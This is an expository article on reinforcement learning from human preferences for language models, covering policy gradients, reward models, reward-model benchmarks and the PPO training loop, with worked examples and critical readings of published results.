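# Reinforcement learning from human preferences for fine-tuning language models

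## Background: text generation as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a language model on judgements of its own writing. The model writes a text, a score estimates how much people would like it, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. Developers apply the method after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. They then turn to how the model behaves, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, count reinforcement learning as central to this later phase. The score in this phase may now come from a correct final answer or a code test as well as from a human preference.

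### Tokens, states and actions

A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Google's T5 has about 32,000. At each step, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

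In reinforcement learning, a learner takes actions, sees the situation change, and collects rewards. The standard formalism for this is the Markov decision process. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) model text generation as such a process in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, and Yang and colleagues use nearly the same terms four years later. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. The action is the next token, so the action space is the whole vocabulary. The transition to the next state is deterministic because it only appends the chosen token. The policy, which gives each action a probability in each state, is the language model itself.

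An episode starts from a prompt and stops when the policy picks an end token or reaches a length limit. The generated text is called a rollout. The reward is usually zero at every step except the last, because most ways of judging a text require the whole text. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For text, γ is usually 1, so the final reward counts as much for the first token as for the last.

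Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat the entire answer, rather than each token, as a single action, a set-up that statisticians call a contextual bandit. With one reward at the end and no discounting, the objective in both views is the expected reward of a finished text.

Language is awkward for reinforcement learning because there are so many possible actions. There are about 10<sup>113</sup> possible continuations of only 24 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Video games, on which much of modern reinforcement learning was developed, typically offer far fewer actions at each step.

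### Why imitation does not optimise a preference

The obvious alternative is to show the model good examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes pairs of a prompt x and an example answer y, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each example token given the tokens before it. This works well, and almost everyone still does it first. But it trains the model to predict what the writers of the examples put next, which is a different target from text that readers prefer.

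In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain how maximizing likelihood differs from producing high-quality text. The likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to assign probability to every example in the data, including the bad ones.

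During SFT the model also always continues a human-written prefix, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. An earlier remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the human text as the target. In their example of how this goes wrong, the target sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", so the training forces it to produce "walk" again.

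There is a practical reason too. Good example answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness seldom have one correct answer. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Why the score cannot simply be differentiated

Even if the score is what matters, a language model can't be trained on it directly by gradient descent, which requires knowing how the objective changes when a parameter changes very slightly. This is easy for the SFT objective because it is a smooth function of the probabilities, but the score of a sampled text doesn't change smoothly. If the probability of a word rises from 0.600 to 0.601, the program will almost always draw the same word as before and get the same score, but occasionally it will draw a different word and the score will jump. This leaves no slope to follow,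 even if the scorer is itself a neural network, because the jump comes from sampling the word. Often the scorer has no derivative either, as when it is a count of matching phrases or a person.

The way round is to differentiate the *expected* score instead. The expectation is a sum over possible texts of probability times reward, and the probabilities are smooth in θ. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of the whole sum becomes

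$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

This is the simplest form of the policy gradient. The reward enters only as a number, so its gradient isn't needed. There are too many possible texts to sum over, but the right-hand side is an average over texts that the policy writes, so we can estimate it from samples. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples a text, scores it, and takes a step along the gradient of the text's log-probability, multiplied by the score. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output, with each text weighted by its reward.

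### A two-token example

In a made-up example, a policy completes the prompt "The soup was" with exactly two tokens. The first is "very" (probability 0.6) or "not" (0.4). The second is "good" or "bad", with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 after "very" and 0.5 each after "not". The reward measures praise and is 1 for "very good", 0.5 for "not bad", and 0 for the other two completions. The policy writes "very good" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and "not bad" with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the expected reward is 0.18 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.28.

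Suppose the policy writes "very good". With a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for the logit of the chosen token and −p for the logit of every other token, where p is each token's own probability. Multiplying by the reward of 1 gives +0.4 for "very" and −0.4 for "not" at the first step, then +0.7 for "good" and −0.7 for "bad" at the second. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises the probability of "very" from 0.60 to 0.69 and that of "good" after it from 0.30 to 0.46, so the probability of the whole text rises from 0.18 to 0.32.

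That was a lucky draw. The table shows how much each of the four texts pushes the logit of "very", first with the plain reward and then with the reward minus a baseline, which here is the expected reward of 0.28.

| Text | Probability | Reward | Push on "very" | Push with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 0.18 | 1 | +0.400 | +0.288 |
| very bad | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | −0.112 |
| not good | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.168 |
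| not bad | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.300 | −0.132 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **+0.012** | **+0.012** |

The average REINFORCE update is correct because "very" leads to an expected reward of 0.30 and "not" to 0.25, so "very" should become slightly more likely. But the average is tiny compared with the individual updates, which range from −0.3 to +0.4, so any single update is very noisy. The baseline cuts the variance from 0.047 to 0.029 without changing the average, which is why practically every later method uses some version of it.

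The last column also shows that the update for "very bad" makes "very" less likely, even though the best available text starts with "very". This happens because a single score for the whole text cannot separate the good first choice from the poor second one. The effect averages out quickly with two tokens, but takes many samples to do so with two hundred.

### The order that became standard

Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE to neural text generation, using automatic scores as the reward. These were BLEU, which measures how many short phrases a text shares with a reference, and ROUGE, a similar measure for summaries. REINFORCE did not converge in a reasonable time when it started from a random policy. They argued for starting from a trained model because its perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, was about 50 on their data, compared with about 10,000 for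 a random model. Their method, MIXER, therefore began with ordinary supervised training, then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it towards the start.

The reinforcement learning method MIXER beat supervised training on all three tasks tested, raising BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 in translation and ROUGE from 13.01 to 16.22 in summarisation. But the summariser trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the purely supervised model's 8.16. The policy gets better at whatever the reward measures, which may not improve the text if the reward is a poor measure of quality.

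In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scored text using human judgments instead of a formula. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a prompt, and a reward model, a network trained to predict such choices, then supplied the score. The policy was a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a descendant of REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the policy. For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for evaluators to prefer the trained model's positive-sentiment continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarisation used 60,000 comparisons but worked less well, producing "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written references, but they preferred the first three sentences of the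 article to both. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues, many of them the same people, settled the procedure into the order that textbooks now give:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on example answers.
2. Collect human comparisons between sampled answers and train a reward model on them.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning against that reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point.

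"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also reports much closer supervision of labellers. On one task, summarizing Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of this advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, but the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of its comparisons with the human-written summaries.

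In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from a single task to following written instructions in general. They applied it to GPT-3, using prompts that customers had submitted to OpenAI. The resulting models, InstructGPT, followed explicit constraints more reliably and gave answers that labellers found more appropriate.

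### The doubt

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known criticism of using reinforcement learning for text generation. It argues that the reward may not be what improves the translations. This is more specific and, if true, more serious than the claim later papers tend to cite it for, that reinforcement learning is unstable.

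A pre-trained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so REINFORCE mostly samples and reinforces those tokens, even when a less probable one would be better. Choshen and colleagues simulated this for a single choice among 30,715 tokens. When the best token began in second place, training brought it to the top. When it began third or fourth, 100,000 steps were not enough, and when it began lower, its probability had hardly changed after a million. In their real translation system, the right token was ranked fourth or lower in about half of the cases where the model did not already rank it first.

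Choshen and colleagues then gave every translation the same reward, 1. This should not change the model on average, since in the soup example the average push on "very" would be 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. But any single draw is more likely than not to raise the probability of "very", because "very" is the more likely word, and over a short run words that are already likely tend to become more so. The translation system's BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a real reward and to 30.72 with the constant one. They suspected that much of the improvement came from this sharpening of the distribution, which they called the peakiness effect.

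Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, reran the test under more conditions. They too found little improvement when the model trained further on data it had already learned from, at most about half a BLEU point. But when they adapted a model to a new kind of text, an informative reward raised the score by up to 4.5 points with the policy gradient and up to 6.7 with a variant that compares five sampled translations of each sentence. A constant reward raised it by about 0.1 at best. They explain the earlier result by saying that the model had almost nothing left to learn, so informative and constant rewards gave similar results.

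This seems right, and it answers the most serious part of the criticism, but some of the criticism still holds. Supervised training on translations from the new domain gained about nine points, more than any of the reinforcement methods, so the case for rewards is strongest where no reference texts exist. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also agree that all these methods would fail from a random start. Both papers used BLEU as the reward, with a single reference per sentence, which is a harsher setting than open-ended writing, where many next words are acceptable.

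By 2022, OpenAI had reported impressive results with reinforcement learning (RL), but elsewhere RL had a reputation for difficulty that few people could check. Ramamurthy and colleagues asked, "is RL a practical paradigm for NLP?" (natural language processing). They blamed the reputation partly on a lack of open code and shared benchmarks, and pointed out that the data behind InstructGPT was not public. They released a toolkit, RL4LMs, and a benchmark, GRUE, together with an algorithm, NLPO, which narrows the choice of tokens at each step. NLPO is based on the hypothesis, in line with Choshen and colleagues' work, that the size of the vocabulary is a core cause of the instability of RL training.

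## Where the reward comes from and how reward models are tested

The policy gradient uses the reward only as a number, so anything that turns a finished text into a number can supply it. The first release of RL4LMs offered 16 metrics and rewards. They differ mainly in what they need besides the text, which may be a reference answer, labels or human comparisons. More recent systems also get the reward from a second language model that follows written instructions.

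### Comparison with a reference text

The oldest automatic scores, including BLEU and ROUGE, measure how much the wording of the policy's text overlaps with a human-written reference. BLEU measures the proportion of one- to four-word phrases in the policy's text that also appear in the reference, and lowers the score if the text is too short. ROUGE usually measures the proportion of the reference that also appears in the policy's text. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with different endings, and lowers the score when the matching words are in a different order.

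Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Friday". The sentence "The committee rejected the new budget on Friday" shares seven of its eight words and five of its seven word pairs. The paraphrase "On Friday, members passed next year's spending plan" shares only two words and one pair. Scoring by shared words therefore ranks the false sentence far above the true one.

Learned similarity metrics are designed to compare meanings instead. BERTScore uses BERT, a pre-trained language model, to turn each token into a vector that reflects its context, then matches each token to the most similar one in the other text. BLEURT is a version of BERT trained further to predict human ratings of texts. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that these metrics generally agree with human judgement better than word counts do. "Spending plan" can count as close to "budget", for example. But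 "approved" and "rejected" also tend to have similar vectors, because they occur in similar contexts, so a similarity score may still miss the reversal. Ramamurthy and colleagues also warn that it is easy to find nonsense that scores highly on neural metrics.

All of these scores require a reference and penalize outputs for differing from it. That is tolerable for translation, but a request for advice or a poem has thousands of good answers that look nothing like any given reference.

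### Classifiers, and what a label is worth

A classifier needs no reference text. It gives the probability that a text belongs to some class, such as positive reviews. Ramamurthy and colleagues used one for a task in which GPT-2 reads the opening of an IMDB film review and continues it for 48 tokens, as positively as possible, even if the opening is hostile. The reward came from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they trained on labelled reviews. Such a classifier measures only one property, so a continuation that repeats "highly recommended" and never mentions the film can score very well.

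They used this task to test whether a fixed data budget is better spent on labelling more reviews to improve the reward or on collecting more positive reviews for the model to imitate. They trained the reward classifier on different shares of the labelled reviews and ran PPO and NLPO against each version, then trained GPT-2 by imitation on the positive reviews in the same shares. A classifier trained on all the labels scored the results.

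| Share of data | Imitation of positive reviews | PPO with reward from labels | NLPO with reward from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0.492 | 0.487 |
| 10% | 0.531 (1,000 reviews) | 0.598 (2,000 labels) | 0.599 (2,000 labels) |
| 50% | 0.536 (5,000 reviews) | 0.593 (10,000 labels) | 0.617 (10,000 labels) |
| 100% | 0.539 (10,000 reviews) | 0.605 (20,000 labels) | 0.637 (20,000 labels) |

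Reinforcement learning with 2,000 labels reached a sentiment score of about 0.60, while imitating 10,000 positive reviews reached 0.54. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that improving the reward can be more data-efficient than collecting demonstrations.

The result is real, but it's weaker than "5 times more data" in the paper's summary makes it sound. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 reviews raised the imitation score by only 0.008, so the extra data added almost nothing and was not hard to beat. The reviews were probably the wrong kind of example. Positive reviews mostly begin positively, but the test also included hostile openings that the model had to follow with positive text. Examples written for that purpose might have worked much better, but the experiment did not include any.

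The evaluation is also biased towards reinforcement learning, because the reward and the final score both come from classifiers trained on the same labels. The difference was smaller when crowdworkers rated the positivity of continuations. PPO averaged 3.58 and NLPO 3.61, compared with 3.43 for imitation, and neither method's lead over imitation was statistically significant.

Labelling a review takes a quick read and a click, while writing one takes several minutes. Ramamurthy and colleagues point out that their count leaves out this advantage of labels. In this case nobody had to collect either, because the dataset already contained both the reviews and their labels.

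Sentiment is also unusually easy to label. Readers mostly agree about it, and 2,000 labels were nearly enough to get the best result from PPO. Using ten times as many improved the result by 0.007, well within the variation between runs. Summarisation is harder to judge, and Ziegler and colleagues' policy learned to copy from the source text despite far more labels. Where raters disagree, each item needs several of them, and judging a long technical answer properly can take nearly as long as writing one. Labels also improve the policy only through a reinforcement learning run, which is harder and more expensive than imitation. It makes sense to compare the two approaches by hours of work and computing costs, and the result will depend on the task.

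### From comparisons to a score

Most of what people want from an answer has no ready-made label. Raters can compare two answers instead, but the policy gradient needs a number for each answer separately. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

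$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the first exponential leaves an expression in the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. If one answer scores 1.5 more than the other, the probability that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.5</sup>), or about 82%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

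The training loss follows by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, one for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximisation into minimisation. The result, averaged over pairs of a chosen answer y<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>r</sub>, is

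$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,y_r) - r_\theta(x,y_c)}\big)\big].$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1.5 has a loss of 0.20, while a pair ranked wrongly by the same gap has a loss of 1.70. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap is one minus the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. This is 0.82 for the wrongly ranked pair and 0.18 for the correctly ranked one, so the wrongly ranked pair has a stronger effect on the scores during training.

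The network that produces the score is normally a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer produces a single number for the prompt and the whole answer, instead of a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 such models with the loss above. Researchers usually go through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting, but eight of the eighteen best models in the paper's comparison of base models and data were trained with two passes.

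The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 on one question and 2 on another does not show that the first answer is better. The model also gives each answer one score for all raters. If half the raters strongly prefer a short answer and half a long one, the best fit gives both answers the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent. And since the data records only the choice, it gives the reward model no information about whether a rater chose a summary for its accuracy or for its length.

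### A small test of the whole procedure

Ramamurthy and colleagues tried learning from comparisons on CommonGen, a task in which the model receives a few concepts and must write a sensible sentence using all of them. They paired a sentence from a supervised model with one from a model given further NLPO training, and asked three crowdworkers which they preferred for common sense and fluency. This gave 417 pairs.

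Agreement among the raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A version of T5 with 11 billion parameters then learned to predict the majority choice. Its AUC on test data was 69.5, compared with 50 for guessing, which means it would score a randomly drawn preferred sentence above a randomly drawn rejected one about 70% of the time.

Finally, Ramamurthy and colleagues trained one policy on this reward model and another on METEOR, and had people compare the results. People preferred the policy trained on human choices 682 times (54%) and the one trained on METEOR 587 times (46%). Ramamurthy and colleagues report that a gap this large would have a probability below 0.01 if people had no real preference.

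It is encouraging that a reward model trained on only 417 noisy comparisons beat an established metric. But the effect is small, and perhaps less certain than the reported figure suggests. The 1,269 judgments are exactly three times 423, so they look like individual votes, with three people judging each pair. Votes on the same pair are not independent, and a rough correction using the agreement found earlier would raise the p-value to about 0.03. The reward model was also fifty times larger than the policy it trained, which is a lot of computation for a gain of four percentage points over an even split.

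### AI judges and rubrics

A language model can also judge answers by writing its verdict. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these generative reward models from those that compute a single number. The model receives the prompt, one or more answers, and instructions for judging. It writes a rating or a choice, often with an explanation, and a program extracts the reward from that text. Any capable model can do this without new training.

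The format in which judges give their verdicts matters. Malik and colleagues tried asking judges to pick the best of four answers and, separately, to rate each answer from 1 to 10. The ratings were often too coarse, and several of the four answers received the same number. Tied ratings are no use for reinforcement learning because they don't show which answer is better. Asking for a choice avoids ties, but the choice can depend on the order in which the answers appear, so evaluators commonly shuffle them.

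AI judges also produce much of the data for ordinary reward models. One of the two main datasets in Malik and colleagues' experiments contains 270,000 comparisons, all made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A reward model trained on those comparisons learns GPT-4o's preferences, which may differ from human ones.

A rubric lists the criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet, and the judge checks the answer against it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics with about five criteria per question, each reflecting what one particular user wanted to know. In 97.5% of cases, its judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, agreed with human raters about which of two answers was better.

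That figure comes from easy cases, because Ma and colleagues produced each pair by telling a model to satisfy the rubric in one answer and avoid satisfying it in the other. Human raters gave the two kinds of answer average scores of about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the rubric. Two attempts by the same policy during training will usually score much closer together. A judge with a rubric also gives no credit for good qualities the rubric leaves out, so a policy may learn to satisfy the criteria and neglect everything else.

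Letting a model write the criteria can help. When Ma and colleagues gave reward models a user's past questions directly, accuracy fell because the models had never seen such input in training. When a separate model first turned the history into a rubric, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. Zhang and colleagues train a judge to write culturally specific criteria before its verdict, rewarding it for correct verdicts and well-structured criteria. They did this because most existing reward models responded more to surface features, such as the explicit name of a culture, than to whether an answer suited that culture.

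### How benchmarks test a reward model

Testing a reward model properly requires a full reinforcement learning run, so researchers want a test that takes less compute. The standard one uses a set of prompts with answers of known quality. The reward model scores the answers, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives the right answer the highest score.

RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used test of this kind. It pairs a good answer with a bad one, using prompts from existing evaluations of language models. RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts but varies the style and length of the answers to find reward models that favor style over content. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and another based on correct and incorrect answers to five existing tests of knowledge,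 mathematics, coding and following instructions.

Reusing prompts creates a risk of contamination. If the reward model or policy has already been exposed to the prompts, that exposure may explain both a high benchmark score and good results after training. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are therefore unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, each with four answers. Normally only one is right, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% with two answers. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

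The six subjects differ in how Malik and colleagues decided which answer was right:

- **Factuality:** GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both checked the answers, and the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed were dropped.
- **Precise instructions:** a program checks a constraint, such as answering without the letter u.
- **Mathematics:** several models' majority answer served as the key, and the team then checked every item by hand.
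- **Safety:** a detailed policy on which requests a model should refuse supplied the labels, again with manual checks.
- **Focus:** the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered question.
- **Ties:** some questions have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should put every right answer above every wrong one, and should not favour red over green by more than it favours either over a wrong answer.

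The best model in the published ranking, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5% and was by far the strongest at mathematics. Dedicated reward models can evidently compete with far larger general models, though not in every subject.

### Whether the scores predict training results

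Reward models have two common uses, and RewardBench 2 predicts performance in one much better than in the other. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per question, on mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had also tried stronger models, but those answered correctly so often that the reward model's choice made little difference.

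Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with PPO using each of 17 reward models, then averaged its results over nine tests. The average before PPO was 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three of the same kind, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
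| Two built from Tulu, with different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, yet the policies trained with them all finished within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The correlation between benchmark score and policy performance, calculated from the published figures, is −0.26, which is no evidence of a relationship with only nine models. Including the three deliberately spoiled models raises it to +0.88. The benchmark can separate broken reward models from working ones, but at least in this experiment, it did not predict which working model would train the best policy.

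Part of this may be because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any reward model whose policy improved and then got worse. There may also be a limit to how high this policy can score on the tests with this data, and a decent reward model may be enough to reach it. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on comparisons without a reward model, reached 60.3 from the same starting point.

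Accuracy also depends only on which answer scores highest, not on how far apart the scores are, which affects the size of each policy update in PPO. Malik and colleagues cite Noam Razin and others (2025), who found that the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers also affects how well training goes. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but only by a tiny margin, the policy could still learn very slowly.

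### On-policy and off-policy reward models

The reward models built from Llama had the highest scores, but the highest-scoring one, in the bottom row of the table, raised the policy only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between on-policy and off-policy reward models. In reinforcement learning generally, on-policy data is data that the current policy produced. They use the term more loosely, calling a reward model on-policy if it descends from the same line of models as the policy and was trained on prompts like those in the PPO run.

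Either kind of mismatch lowered the policy's score. The two reward models built from Tulu but trained on another group's comparisons led to policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Using a different starting model lowered scores more, even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both start from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Changing the strength of the penalty for drift did not remove the gap, which was similarly hard to predict from RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE scores.

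It is not clear why this happens. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, so a Llama-based one might push a Tulu policy towards writing more like Llama. But the Llama-based models were also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers by Tulu, so they had no general difficulty judging Tulu's writing. A more likely explanation is that best-of-N only selects from text the starting model writes, while PPO moves the policy towards text on which the reward model may make different errors. That would not explain why shared ancestry protects against those errors.

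Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of the reward model at the top of a ranking and train a new one starting from their own policy, rather than download the top model itself. This advice seems sound, although the evidence comes from one policy of one size, with only three reward models in the worst group.

### Narrower benchmarks

A benchmark might predict the results of training better if it tested the qualities that training is meant to improve. Zhang and colleagues built CARB, a benchmark for cultural knowledge with 8,576 items covering ten cultures. They trained the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models, using GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results on cultural tests. Scores on M-RewardBench,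 a translation of the general RewardBench into other languages, accounted for less than 10%.

Both benchmarks scored the same 17 reward models, so the difference between them is good evidence that subject matter is important. The 60% is harder to interpret because, as the three spoiled models showed, a benchmark that can't tell good reward models apart can still produce a high correlation when the models vary widely in quality. The reward models also came from various base models, which evidently did not eliminate the relationship as it did for Malik and colleagues.

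The 2026 result from Ma and colleagues is less convincing. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers that supposedly differ only in how well they suit a particular user. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored at most 75.94% in any of three subject areas. But in the main test, the reward models were shown nothing about the user, so they had no direct information about the user's preference. They could still beat chance because the rejected answers were somewhat worse in general. Human raters scored the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the chosen ones 4.9 or more.

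Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Their evidence comes from training a Qwen policy with half a billion parameters on six reward models. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO and 0.26 with those of best-of-N. Two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO. However, six models in random order would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four, and the paper gives confidence intervals only for each reward model's accuracy, not for the correlation. For now, a short training run with the actual policy is a more trustworthy test.

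## PPO: one round of training, step by step

REINFORCE uses each batch of texts for only one update, because its formula holds only for texts that the current policy generated. This is wasteful, since generating the texts is often the slowest part of training. PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, makes several updates from each batch and removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one round. It also estimates a separate credit for each token.

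### Four models and the order of work

PPO normally needs four models in memory, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, explain in describing their open-source training framework:

- The **policy**, or actor, writes the texts. Training changes it.
- The **value network**, or critic, reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. Training changes it too.
- The **reward model** scores finished texts and stays fixed.
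- The **reference model** is a frozen copy of the starting policy, against which the program measures drift.

One round of training then runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes an answer to each, and the program stores the log-probability of every token at the moment of writing.
3. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference model.
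4. The value network predicts the remaining reward at every position, and the program works out each token's advantage, meaning how much better the choice turned out than expected.
5. The program goes over the batch several times, updating the policy and the value network, and then discards the batch.

PPO does not need a fifth model to hold the policy from before the update, because the later steps need nothing from that policy except its stored log-probabilities.

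In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used the openly available Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to reproduce OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. In each round, the policy summarised 512 posts and then trained on those summaries four times. Training ran to a million summaries, or about 1,950 rounds, so the policy summarised each of the 116,722 posts eight or nine times.

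The reward model gives one score per text, but the drift penalty applies to every token. The reward for token t of a text with T tokens is therefore

$$r_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & t = T \\ 0 & t < T, \end{cases}$$

where π<sub>old</sub> is the policy that wrote the text, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, R is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05, so a token that the policy had made twice as likely as in the reference model cost 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

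### From one score to an advantage for each token

In the soup example, REINFORCE with a baseline penalised "very" whenever "bad" followed it. A value network can fix this. If it is perfectly accurate and we ignore the drift penalty, it predicts the expected reward from each position, which is 0.28 after the prompt "The soup was", 0.30 after "very" and 0.25 after "not".

The temporal-difference residual measures how much the prospects changed when the policy chose a token:

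$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here V is the value network's prediction, γ is the discount factor, and V is zero once the text has ended. With γ = 1, choosing "very" has a residual of 0 + 0.30 − 0.28 = +0.02, whichever word follows. Choosing "good" next has a residual of 1 + 0 − 0.30 = +0.70, while choosing "bad" has a residual of 0 + 0 − 0.30 = −0.30, so the low reward now counts against "bad" and not against "very".

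If the value network were always right, the residual would be all that PPO needed. But it starts out ignorant and remains imperfect, and when it is wrong the residuals are wrong too. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore adds in the residuals of later tokens, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

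The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is just the token's own residual. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the later value predictions cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, so the advantage is the total reward from that token on, minus V(s<sub>t</sub>). The value network is then only a baseline, and errors in its later predictions don't affect the token's advantage.

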